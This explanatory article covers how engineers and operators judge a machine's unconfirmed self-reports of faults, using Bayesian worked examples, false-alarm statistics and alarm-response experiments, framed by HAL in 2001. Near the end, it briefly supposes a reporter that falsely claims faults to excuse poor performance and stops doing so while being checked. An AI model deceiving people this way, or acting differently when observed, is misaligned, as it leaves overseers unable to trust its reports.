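# How people judge a machine's reports of its own faults when checks do not confirm them

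## What is a self-reported fault, and why might a check fail to confirm it?

A self-reported fault is a machine's statement that something in itself has failed, is failing or is unreliable. For example, an aircraft computer flags a failed unit, an automated car signals that it cannot continue, or a language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind chatbots) adds a note that its answer broke an instruction. The report stays unconfirmed if a later check does not reproduce the fault or if nobody is able to check. People must then decide whether to act on the report and what to think of the machine. Few experiments have tested exactly this situation. Much of the evidence comes from alarms about outside events, such as collision warnings, and from engineers' maintenance records.

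The best-known case comes from the science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL, the computer that runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter, predicts that a unit in the ship's antenna will fail completely within 72 hours. The astronaut Dave Bowman replaces the unit with a spare, tests the original and finds nothing wrong. HAL proposes putting the original back and letting it fail. A twin computer on Earth, working from the same data, then finds no fault in the unit, and Mission Control tentatively concludes that HAL is mistaken. HAL attributes the disagreement to human error.

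### Built-in tests

In this scene, HAL does the job of a built-in test, which is hardware or software inside a machine that checks the machine and reports faults. The simplest kind compares a signal with fixed limits and reports a fault when the signal goes outside them. In *Smart BIT/TSMD Integration*, a study for a US Air Force laboratory, Cooper, Hailer and colleagues (1991) simulated the output of an air data computer, which works out an aircraft's altitude and speed. In the simulated fault, the computer's self-test code changed and one altitude reading dropped to zero, while a second stayed at 12,200 feet.

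After such a report, maintenance staff usually remove the suspect unit and send it to a workshop for bench testing. If the unit passes, the verdict is "no fault found". Ungar stresses in *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* that this verdict covers very different cases, some with a real defect and some without.

### Three explanations of an unconfirmed report

Chance is one reason a check might not confirm a reported fault. A burst of electromagnetic interference can briefly push a sensor's signal over its limit, and if the machine's test samples the signal at that moment, it will flag a healthy unit. By the time a technician checks the unit, the interference has gone and the technician finds no fault.

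NASA's *False Alarm Mitigation Techniques*, a guide for builders of space hardware, recommends that a built-in test flag a failure only when a signal has stayed out of limits for a set time, or when several tests in a row identify the same failure. On the Space Shuttle, five computers received the same data, and the system declared a failure only if a majority of them detected it. Simpson and Sheppard warn in *Analysis of False Alarms During System Design* (1992) that wider limits and repeated sampling can also hide real faults, and a filter that discards every brief anomaly will discard real faults that are brief.

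An intermittent fault is a real fault that appears only at times or under certain conditions, such as vibration or cold, so a report of one may be right even when a check finds nothing. Ungar's example is avionics that fail at high altitude and then work perfectly in a workshop that cannot recreate the altitude. Corroded connectors, bad solder joints and tin whiskers (hair-thin growths of metal that can short a circuit) can all cause intermittent faults. Some faults are too brief for bench tests to detect. According to NCMS's *Wiring Issues Solved at NSWC Crane*, manufacturers do not design conventional test equipment to catch momentary failures. (NCMS was describing a tester built to catch them, so it had some reason to stress the gap.) Other faults do not belong to any single unit. If a cable between two boxes works loose, the aircraft has a real fault, but each box will pass its own test.

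The last possibility is a defect in the monitor, the part of the machine that reports faults. A failed component in the test circuit, for example, can make the circuit signal a fault whether or not the unit it tests is working. A working unit will then pass every bench test, and its replacement will probably trigger the same report. In its guidance, NASA therefore asks for test hardware at least as reliable as the hardware it tests.

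A monitor can also be wrong because of a design error, even when nothing is broken. Ungar illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that takes the position of a clock's hands and gives the time. When both hands point to 12, it always outputs "12:00 noon", which is wrong at midnight. Repairs can't fix this error, and every copy of the circuit will make it. The twin in *2001* is informative because it would presumably share any error in HAL's design. When the two disagree over the same data, the problem is therefore more likely to be in one particular computer.

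A defective monitor's report can be false about the unit and still be a symptom of a real fault in the machine, perhaps a worse one. The astronauts in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* disagree about whether they are facing such a case. According to LitCharts' study guide, Bowman suggests that HAL's fault predictor could be wrong, while Frank Poole thinks their own test equipment is more likely to be at fault.

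A passed bench test fits all three explanations, so it is hard to count how often each one applies. Simpson and Sheppard argue that nobody can measure false alarms in the field without a thorough post-mortem of every maintenance event. They cite a study of more than 22,000 such events on 38 systems. It grouped the faults that technicians could not duplicate into 12 categories and classed five of those categories as false alarms. Ungar also uses a list of 12 causes, taken from an earlier report that Simpson co-wrote, but classes ten as false alarms. Much of the difference seems to come from how they define a false alarm. Ungar mainly wants to know whether the workshop could have repaired the unit it received, and so counts a ground crew's mistake as a false alarm.

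Some engineers call any detection that nobody can repeat a "false alarm", so every intermittent fault counts as one. The US military standards that Simpson and Sheppard quote define the term more strictly, as a report of a fault where no fault exists. Under that definition, an unconfirmed report may or may not be a false alarm, and the bench test alone does not show which.

Recording the conditions in which a fault is reported can help. Cooper and colleagues fed temperature and vibration data, along with the built-in test's reports, to software that could match each report to the conditions at that moment. One of their methods moved to an "intermittent" state and continued monitoring before giving a final diagnosis, rather than declaring a hard fault immediately. They demonstrated this on simulated flights in a laboratory, which does not establish that it works in service.

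### Whether anyone was able to check

A report can go unconfirmed because a check found no fault or because nobody could check. A technician who tests a flagged unit and finds no fault has some evidence against the report, and that evidence is stronger if the test usually catches real faults. A flight crew that cannot reach the unit has only the report to go on. Many faults are never checked. Ungar mentions the computer that hangs and works again after a restart, which its owner never sends in for repair.

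Some checks have little chance of detecting the reported fault. A bench test at ground level, for example, is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only at altitude. Bowman's test of the antenna unit has a similar weakness, which is easy to miss in the film. According to Filmsite's *2001* synopsis, HAL reported that the unit was still within its operational limits and would stay there until it failed. The unit would therefore pass the test even if HAL was right, so the clean result is weak evidence against HAL, and the twin's verdict is stronger evidence. HAL's proposal to reinstall the unit and wait to see whether it failed would have been a much better test, but if HAL was right, the crew would have lost their link with Earth for a while.

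### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A machine's fault report is a hit if the fault exists and a false alarm if it does not. A miss is a real fault that the machine does not report. The base rate is how often real faults occur, whether or not the machine reports them. The positive predictive value is the share of the machine's fault reports that are true, and it is usually the number that matters to somebody looking at a warning light.

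The positive predictive value can be surprisingly low. Take a monitor that catches 80% of real faults and wrongly flags 40% of healthy cases, and suppose that 5% of cases are faulty. In 1,000 cases it gives these results:

| | Machine reports a fault | Machine reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| No fault present | 380 false alarms | 570 correct silences | 950 |
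| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 reports, only 40 (9.5%) are true, even though the monitor catches four faults in five. The share of reports that are true, called the positive predictive value, is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate of faults, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-flag rate. If half the cases were faulty, two in three of the same monitor's reports would be true. A long run of false reports is therefore poor evidence that a monitor is broken, because a monitor working to specification will also produce one when faults are rare enough.

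Even a better monitor can produce mostly false reports when faults are rare. Ungar repeats a worked example with 95% detection, a 10% false-flag rate and a 3% base rate of faults, in which only 23% of the reports are true. Cutting the false-flag rate to 2%, which Ungar describes as a typical specification that many systems struggle to meet, raises the figure to about 60%. Ungar's list of assumptions describes the 10% as the share of systems diagnosed as faulty that are in fact good, but the formula uses it as the share of good systems that draw a fault report. Under the first definition, 90% of the reports would be true.

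A workshop can count the fault reports it confirms, but that count misses real intermittent faults that do not appear during a bench test. The share of reports that are confirmed can therefore be well below the share that are true.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is a review whose terms much later research uses. It defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or machine, expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust that matches the machine's capabilities is calibrated, trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

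Lee and See add that people can trust one function of a machine and not another. So a pilot might reasonably trust a computer to navigate but doubt its reports of faults in its own sensors.

Behaviour needs separate terms. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a report when the machine gives one. Reliance, in this narrow sense, is taking no action while the machine reports nothing. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for using automation at all.)

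Researchers can compute compliance and reliance from a log of decisions. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, participants searched X-ray images of bags with an automated aid. Compliance was the percentage of alarms after which they rejected the bag, and reliance was the percentage of all-clears after which they passed it. The aid reported on bags, not on itself, but the same calculations would work for a machine that flags its own faults.

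Such percentages don't directly measure trust. A mechanic with perfectly calibrated trust in the monitor in the table would expect about one in ten of its reports to be correct, but might still inspect the unit every time, because an inspection is inexpensive and a missed fault could bring down an aircraft. That mechanic's compliance would be 100% despite low trust. Lee and See point out that operators may also trust automation and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it.

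Measurements support this, though not uniformly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. The literature summary in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) includes one study that found a strong relationship and others in which stated trust did not match actual use. Questionnaires are also imperfect measures of trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, note that filling one in interrupts the task, and that one given afterwards depends on memory.

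Kohn and colleagues also list verification, which means checking a machine's output before acting on it. It may be the most informative behaviour when reports are unconfirmed, and researchers commonly read it as a sign of distrust. But people also consider the time and effort that checking takes, and some evidence suggests that operators with too little to do check routinely.

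## How much should an unconfirmed report change what one believes?

A technician who checks a reported fault and finds nothing still has to decide how far to believe the report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives an answer to anyone willing to put numbers on the three explanations: an intermittent fault in the unit, a defective monitor, or chance. Each explanation has a prior, which is its probability before the report. Multiply the prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Then divide by P(evidence), which is the sum of these products over all three explanations:

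P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

Designers of fault-tolerant computers have often used a cruder method than Bayes' rule to decide whether a fault is transient or permanent. They count errors and assume the fault is permanent once the count passes a preset limit. Pizza, Strigini and colleagues (1998) applied Bayes' rule to this decision in *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults*, and found no earlier work that stated the problem in clear probabilistic terms.

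### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft has a built-in test that monitors one unit. Before any report, there is a 1% chance that the unit has an intermittent fault, a 1% chance that the monitor is defective and a 98% chance that both are healthy. Either defect produces a report on 30% of flights. A healthy system produces one by chance on 0.5% of flights.

After each report, a workshop tests the unit. The test misses an intermittent fault 60% of the time. A healthy unit passes 98% of the time. If the monitor is defective, the unit is healthy, so it also passes 98% of the time.

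| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a report per flight | Chance of a clean check | Product | After one report and one clean check | After two of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent fault | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.00180 | 19% | 27% |
| Defective monitor | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.00294 | 31% | 71% |
| Chance (all healthy) | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.00480 | 50% | 2% |

The three products add up to 0.00954, and dividing each by that sum gives the percentages after one report. Multiplying each product by the same two chances again and dividing by the new sum gives the percentages after the second report and check.

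One unconfirmed report should change belief a good deal. The report alone would raise the probability that something is wrong with the unit or the monitor from 2% to 55%, and the clean check lowers it only to about 50%.

A second report nearly rules out chance. A healthy system would produce reports on two given flights about once in 40,000 cases, while either defect would do so nine times in 100. But a bad unit and a bad monitor produce reports equally often in this example, so repetition alone does not show which one is present. After two reports and no checks, each would have a probability of about 49%. Each clean check favours the defective monitor, because it multiplies the odds of a bad unit against a bad monitor by 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61.

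If a clean check follows each report, the probability of the intermittent fault peaks at 27% after two reports, then falls to 19% after three and 12% after four. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found similar reversals wherever a rare hidden failure can produce a run of agreeing results. One of their examples is a police line-up that may be biased towards the suspect. If one line-up in 10,000 has this bias, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 has it, and the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. A biased line-up can explain the witnesses' agreement without the suspect being guilty, just as a defective monitor can explain repeated reports without an intermittent fault.

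How much a failed check should change one's belief depends heavily on whether the model includes a hidden, permanent fault in the checker itself. In one example, Pizza and colleagues considered a processor whose results a system checks 20 times a second. One failed check raised the probability of a permanent fault in the processor to about 10% when temporary faults were ten times as common as permanent ones, and to about 3% when they were 100 times as common. Two failed checks in a row made a permanent fault almost certain. However, they assumed that the checker's errors are independent from one check to the next. A permanently broken checker would also fail a healthy processor twice in a row, so if the model included that possibility, two failed checks would no longer make a permanent processor fault almost certain.

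### What is a clean check worth?

A clean check is evidence against a fault only to the extent that the check would have found it. Suppose the bench in the example can never reproduce flight conditions, so that a unit with an intermittent fault passes with probability 1 instead of 0.6. After two reports and two clean checks, the probability of an intermittent fault is 50%, that of a defective monitor is 48%, and that of chance is 1%. These are almost exactly the probabilities that the two reports alone would give.

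Real benches can come close to this. Aviation Today's *How Lockheed Is Using Intermittent Detection to Diagnose Fighter Jet Faults* describes loose solder joints and ribbon cables that cause trouble only under certain vibrations or G-forces. A test can also miss a fault because of timing. Slides from NCMS (2015) promoting a newer tester report that it monitors all lines continuously and covers 93% of the test period, while a conventional tester covers about 4%. If a fault appeared for an instant at a random moment in the test, those percentages would be the chances of catching it. In the worked example, the probability of an intermittent fault is 27.5% after one report and before any check. A pass on the conventional tester would lower it to 27.1%, and a pass on the newer one would lower it to 2.6%.

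When checks are weak, it also takes more passes to outweigh a failure. Pizza and colleagues calculated how many checks a processor must pass for each one it fails, in the long run, for suspicion of a permanent fault to fade. The ratio was about 17 to 1 when the processor's results were judged almost perfectly and about 45 to 1 when the judging missed half of all erroneous results. Even an endless series of passes usually leaves some probability of a permanent fault, because the fault may have developed only recently or may be one that the tests cannot detect.

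*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) argues that the strength of the inference "nobody has found it, so it isn't there" varies with the quality of the search. Logic textbooks often treat this inference as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The paper's formula for the probability that there is no fault after a clean check is, in effect, *l*(1 − *h*) / (*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*). Here *h* is the probability of a fault before the check, *n* is the chance that the check detects a real fault, and *l* is the chance that it passes a healthy unit. A clean check is nearly conclusive when *n* is close to 1. If *n* equals 1 − *l*, the check fails good and bad units equally often, so a pass leaves the probability of a fault unchanged.

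They also give the example of a train timetable, which normally lists every stop. If Hatfield is not listed for a train, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there. A maintenance log supports the same kind of inference only if staff record every test and every anomaly. In one of their experiments, 73 people rated how convincing various arguments were on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from more reliable sources averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for less reliable ones. This suggests that people can take the quality of evidence into account, but it is weak evidence of how they treat a machine's report on itself, because the arguments were about topics such as privatising public transport.

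### How to tell a bad unit from a bad monitor

After two reports and two uninformative checks, the technician is left with what engineers call an ambiguity group. *A Bayesian Approach to Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Built-In Test* (Sheppard and Kaufman, 2005) defines this as a set of possible diagnoses that no test has yet told apart. Repeating the same test will not split the group if every diagnosis in it predicts the same result. The technician needs a test that should give different results for a bad unit and a bad monitor.

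In one such test, the technician replaces the unit with one known to be good and leaves the monitor in place. If the old unit was at fault, reports should now be as rare as in a healthy aircraft. If the monitor is defective, they should continue on about 30% of flights. Starting from the 27%, 71% and 2% in the table, a report on the next flight would raise the probability of a defective monitor to more than 99%. A quiet flight is weaker evidence, because a defective monitor stays silent on most flights anyway. One quiet flight lowers the probability only to 64%, but ten lower it to 7% and raise the probability that the old unit was at fault to 87%.

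Swapping the unit does not always show whether the unit or its monitor is faulty. If the monitor is inside the unit, the swap removes both, so the test cannot tell which one failed. A wiring fault, such as a loose cable, stays in the aircraft and will look like a defective monitor.

An independent sensor that measures the same quantity avoids some of these problems because it observes the unit in flight at the moment of the report. If both instruments register the anomaly, the monitor is probably working, but if only the monitor does, it becomes more suspect. The sensor should have its own wiring and power supply, and preferably a different design, because otherwise a single cause could distort both readings.

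Simpson and Sheppard proposed a measure, called false-alarm tolerance, of how well a system's existing tests can show whether a fault report is true. It depends on how many pairs of tests can confirm or contradict each other. The ideal value is 0.5, which a simple chain of components reaches when every stage has a test. They advise careful analysis of any system below 0.1. The value tends to fall as systems grow and as designers remove tests that look redundant, because those are often the tests that could have checked a report.

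### When is it worth acting?

Nobody has to wait for belief to settle before acting. Suppose that acting costs *C* whether or not the fault is real, and that it avoids a loss *L* if the fault is real. If the probability of a fault is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

Roulston and Smith apply this rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $10 per person, or $60 in total. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The threshold is therefore a 10% chance of a wolf, so responding would still be worthwhile if as many as 90% of the cries were false.

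In the aircraft example, suppose that replacing the unit costs $5,000 and leaving a faulty one in place costs $100,000, so the threshold for replacement is 5%. After one report and one clean check, the probability of an intermittent fault is 19%, so the airline should replace the unit even though it is probably fine. Replacing the unit does not fix a defective monitor, and the decision to replace the monitor needs a separate threshold based on its own costs. After two reports, it may well be worth replacing both without finding out which was bad.

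The same reasoning can show that a check is not worth making. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the result can change the decision.

In the aircraft example, a pass on the ordinary bench test leaves a 19% probability that the unit is faulty, still above the 5% threshold for replacing it, and a failed test raises that probability. The airline would replace the unit either way, so the bench test cannot affect the decision. A pass on a tester that catches 93% of such faults could change the decision, because it would lower the probability to 2.6%.

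It can be rational to act promptly on a report that is probably false, as with smoke alarms in aircraft cargo holds. These alarms report an outside event rather than a fault in the machine, but the arithmetic is the same. Blake (2000), in *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*, counted 200 false alarms for every real one over the last five years of the period. The typical procedure was still to shut off ventilation, release any fire suppressant and land at the nearest suitable airport, at an estimated cost of $30,000 for a narrow-body aircraft and $50,000 for a wide-body. At that false alarm rate, diverting a wide-body for every alarm breaks even if it avoids an average loss of about $10 million per real event. A fire that destroyed a full airliner would cost far more, though not every real event would end that way, and diversions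 carry risks such as a shorter runway or an unfamiliar airport.

Blake's records also show that in one of the two real smoke events of 1998, the smoke detector was right, but the smoke came from the detector itself.

Being able to check a warning changes how a crew should weigh it. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B747 False Fire Warning Concerns* (2026) contains a captain's account, which NASA had not verified, of a fire warning on a cargo flight carrying flowers. The crew suspected that fog from the cold, damp cargo had triggered it. One of them inspected the hold and found no smoke, and they flew on to their destination. The captain added that a crew unable to rule out a fire would have to assume it was real, even if that meant ditching.

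If the consequences of each choice and the share of true alarms stay the same, the rule leads to the same choice every time. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) note that a purely rational operator with no way to check would therefore respond to every alarm or to none, though people in experiments often respond to only some.

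### What the example leaves out

The priors were invented, and in practice people seldom know them. Field records cannot supply them without the post-mortems that Simpson and Sheppard called for. Yet the answer can depend heavily on them. If one monitor in 1,000 is defective instead of one in 100, then after two reports and two clean checks the probability of an intermittent fault is 75% and that of a defective monitor is 20%, so the intermittent fault becomes the likelier explanation. The chance of a report per flight is just as uncertain. *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis* notes that engineers usually don't know in advance how often an intermittently faulty component will behave correctly, and that the estimate can greatly affect the diagnosis. Repeating the calculation with a range of values is a sensible precaution. If the probability stays above the action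 threshold throughout, the uncertainty does not affect the decision.

The example also treats the two bench tests as independent, with each test having a 60% chance of missing any given intermittent fault. But the bench might instead always miss the same 60% of these faults, perhaps because they appear only in the cold or under vibration, and always catch the rest. A second test on the same bench would then add almost no information, and the probability of an intermittent fault after two reports would be 38%, not 27%.

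Sheppard and Kaufman point out that a built-in test works in the same environment as the unit it tests and may decay for the same reasons. Heat that damages one may also damage the other. The example excludes this possibility by allowing only one defect at a time.

Agreement between checkers is weak evidence when they rely on the same information. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of language-model agents that drew on a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge with access to the original material. The rumours were not about faults in the agents, but a second model asked to confirm a first model's report could fail in the same way. For the same reason, Mission Control in *2001* learned much more from HAL's twin disagreeing with HAL than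 it would have if the twin had agreed.

Finally, the example assumes that nobody gains from a false report or from silence. Roulston and Smith show that an audience's scepticism can change what a reporter should say. In their simplest model, people are more willing to respond to warnings when the reporter requires a higher probability before issuing one. If protective action costs very little, the usual rule is to warn at almost any probability, but the best threshold in this model is about 58%. Designers who expect crews to ignore frequent warnings might likewise set a monitor's limits wide. Each report would then be stronger evidence of a fault, but silence would be weaker evidence that the machine is working properly.

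A reporter might instead gain from claiming faults, for instance if a reported fault excused poor performance. In the calculation, this looks the same as a defective monitor, because in both cases reports keep coming while the unit keeps passing its tests. Repeated reports cannot rule out such a motive, because it persists from one report to the next. A swap or a second sensor can still show that the unit is healthy, but a reporter that can tell when someone is checking may stop making false reports until the check is over.

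## What do people do when they cannot check a report, and what changes when they can?

When people in experiments cannot check alarms, many act on some and ignore others, although acting on all or none would usually give a better average result. Most behave quite differently once they can check. The alarms warned of things like an electric shock or a bad batch of product, rather than faults in the alarm system itself. Participants learned that the alarms were often wrong but had no particular reason to think the system was broken, so they faced only part of the problem posed by a machine's unconfirmed report of its own fault.

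### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, to reports after many false alarms. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied it by threatening people with shocks. The first experiments used only the threat, and later ones added other tasks and a chance to take protective action. In one set-up, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any time before it came. Breznitz noticed that most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so they made little use of the time to wait and see.

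The book also has a chapter on attempts to restore a warning system's credibility by explaining what caused its false alarms. People often can't do this for an unconfirmed report, because nobody knows what caused it.

In *Warning Fatigue*, a thesis on bushfire warnings in Australia, Mackie (2013) describes the cry-wolf effect as something people take for granted. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports it. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), warnings of hazards with a high share of false alarms have become less effective over time at prompting people to act early. In the town of Carnation, where a dam siren has repeatedly sounded in error, one resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted it. If it had gone off that day, she said, she would have waited to find out whether it was real, though she thought waiting was probably the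 wrong decision. She wanted to check the siren rather than ignore it, but checking could take more time than a real flood would leave her.

Responding slowly to a warning can be reasonable. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave participants a tracking task and an automatic detector that warned of a dangerous condition. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. In between, their response times fell into a fast group and a slow group. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal given the bonuses and penalties. Responding quickly to a false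 warning hurt the tracking score, so participants had good reason to respond slowly when a warning was probably false.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, studied how often and how fast people answered alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task that needed thought and coordination, and interrupted it with alarms taken from civilian cockpits. 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of them or none.

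The cost of matching is easy to calculate. Suppose that 70% of reports are true and that nobody can tell which ones. A person who acts on every report is right 70% of the time. A person who matches acts on 70% of reports, chosen in effect at random, and ignores the rest. That person correctly acts on a true report in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and correctly ignores a false one in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58% in total. In general, if a share *q* of reports is true, matching is right with probability

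*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

and the better of the two extreme strategies is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. Matching costs nothing when half the reports are true, because every strategy is then right half the time. It costs most when 75% or 25% are true. At either level an extreme strategy is right 75% of the time and matching 62.5%.

Counting correct decisions treats a needless response and a missed fault as equally bad. When a missed fault is much worse, matching can cost far more. The airline in the earlier example pays $5,000 to replace a unit and $100,000 if it leaves a faulty one in place. Suppose 30 of 100 reports are true. Replacing the unit every time would cost $500,000. If the airline matched, it would replace 30 units for $150,000, but about 21 of the 70 it left in place would be faulty, costing another $2.1 million.

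Outside the laboratory, matching may be more sensible than it looks. A mechanic often has some other clue about which reports are true, so it makes sense to act on the likelier ones. Acting on a few of the others may also reveal that the monitor has improved or got worse. But people also respond to warnings they would do better to ignore. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. They found invalid warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

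*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same 138 students, found that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates. In the Bliss data, both mattered less than the share of true alarms.

### Alarms that nobody could check

Four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with 256 participants in total, give the most detailed evidence of what a check changes. Participants acted as operators in a chemical plant. Containers of finished product arrived about six times a minute, and an alarm system assessed each one. A green light meant that the product was fine, and a red light meant that its molecular weight was too high. After a red light, participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. At the same time, they had to keep ordering chemicals by subtracting one number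 from another and typing in the result.

The alarm system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, the same rates as the monitor in the first section's table. The researchers kept those rates fixed and varied the share of bad containers from 5% to 81%, creating five groups in which the positive predictive value of an alarm was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Participants earned two points for a correct decision about a container, lost two for a wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order. Points raised their pay.

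Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. They estimated the system's accuracy, and the researchers then showed them the true figures. Two blocks of 100 containers followed, without the buzzer.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block, the group at 0.1 answered about 16% of alarms, and the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 answered nearly all. Up to 0.5 the average response rate stayed close to the share of true alarms, which looks like probability matching. The individual records show something else. (For the three lowest levels, the split between columns follows from the statistical tests in the paper.)

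| Positive predictive value | Participants | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some and ignored others | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 people for whom 50% or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and three answered practically all. Almost nobody at the lowest level therefore responded at a rate close to the group's 16% average, about half of which came from one person who answered every alarm. Even the people who answered some alarms did not exactly match their response rate to the share of true alarms. They answered 20% on average when 10% were true and 66% when 50% were true. Their rate was statistically indistinguishable from the share of true alarms only when that share was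 30%.

Across all five groups, 35 of the 56 participants used an extreme strategy, compared with about one in ten in the study by Bliss and colleagues. Training may explain part of the gap, since the Berlin participants had practised with feedback and seen the true figures. Extreme strategies were also common in some of Bliss's later experiments.

Under this scoring, ignoring most alarms was a good strategy. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so answering an alarm earned points on average only if it was more likely true than false. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, and the three groups with the least accurate alarms completed more orders than the other two. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, though not from the point of view of safety. In a real plant, a missed fault is usually much worse than a needless response, and they acknowledge that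 the equal penalties may have led people to ignore more alarms. But answering an alarm took only a couple of clicks, and real responses usually take much more work, so the experiment may overstate how readily people comply when most alarms are true.

The researchers make two recommendations for systems whose alarms nobody can check. If more than half the alarms are true, designers might as well automate the response, since operators will nearly always give it anyway. If fewer are true and a missed event would be serious, operators should have binding orders to respond to every alarm. Airlines already do this with the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with other traffic. Such orders take the decision away from operators, and many people in the experiment who had to decide for themselves ignored nearly every alarm.

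### Did people ignore the alarms because they distrusted them?

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) tested whether trust explains these responses. The usual theory is that people notice how reliable an alarm is, which shapes their trust in it, and that this trust determines what they do. Participants estimated the alarm's reliability after practice and later marked their trust in it on a 20-centimetre line.

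This paper and the first of the four experiments appear to describe the same people. Both report 56 participants, 27 of them women, with a mean age of 26.98, working on the same tasks for the same points. So the 2010 results add detail about that experiment but do not independently confirm it.

People who thought the alarms were more reliable tended to answer them more often, with a correlation of 0.65 (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Trust had a weaker correlation with responses, 0.35, and the analysis found no sign that perceived reliability affected responses through trust.

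Oddly, trust ratings were lowest at 0.5, where half the alarms were true, and somewhat higher at 0.1, where nine in ten were false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mostly reflected how predictable an alarm was. An alarm that is nearly always wrong is predictable, and a person can plan around it. Predictability is quite different from trust as Lee and See define it, which involves expecting the machine to help.

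The finding calls for caution because the standard test for whether an effect works through trust detects straight-line relationships, and it can easily miss the role of a variable that falls and then rises. Participants also rated their trust on a single scale, and 56 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis. In the later paper, participants saw the true figures after giving their own estimates, so those estimates may not be what they believed while they worked.

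Even so, some of these participants may have ignored alarms simply because the other task paid better, and not out of distrust.

### What a check changes

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check a container before deciding. They opened a menu, picked the container from a list, waited two seconds and looked at an image of the heat inside it. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

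Once people could check, nobody at 0.1 or 0.3 ignored 90% of alarms any longer, and only two of the 32 people in those groups ignored more than half in the second block. Checking became the most common response at every level from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.9, participants answered most alarms without checking, but only four or five of the 16 did so for nearly every alarm.

Participants at 0.1 kept checking although about nine checks in ten showed that the alarm was false. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to stop, since they could ignore an alarm and be right nine times in ten, and had expected the most checking at 0.5, where an alarm was as likely to be false as true. Across the groups, people ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first. This is probably the closest that any of these experiments comes to a run of unconfirmed reports, but we can infer little from two short blocks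 about a mechanic who has seen the same warning light for years.

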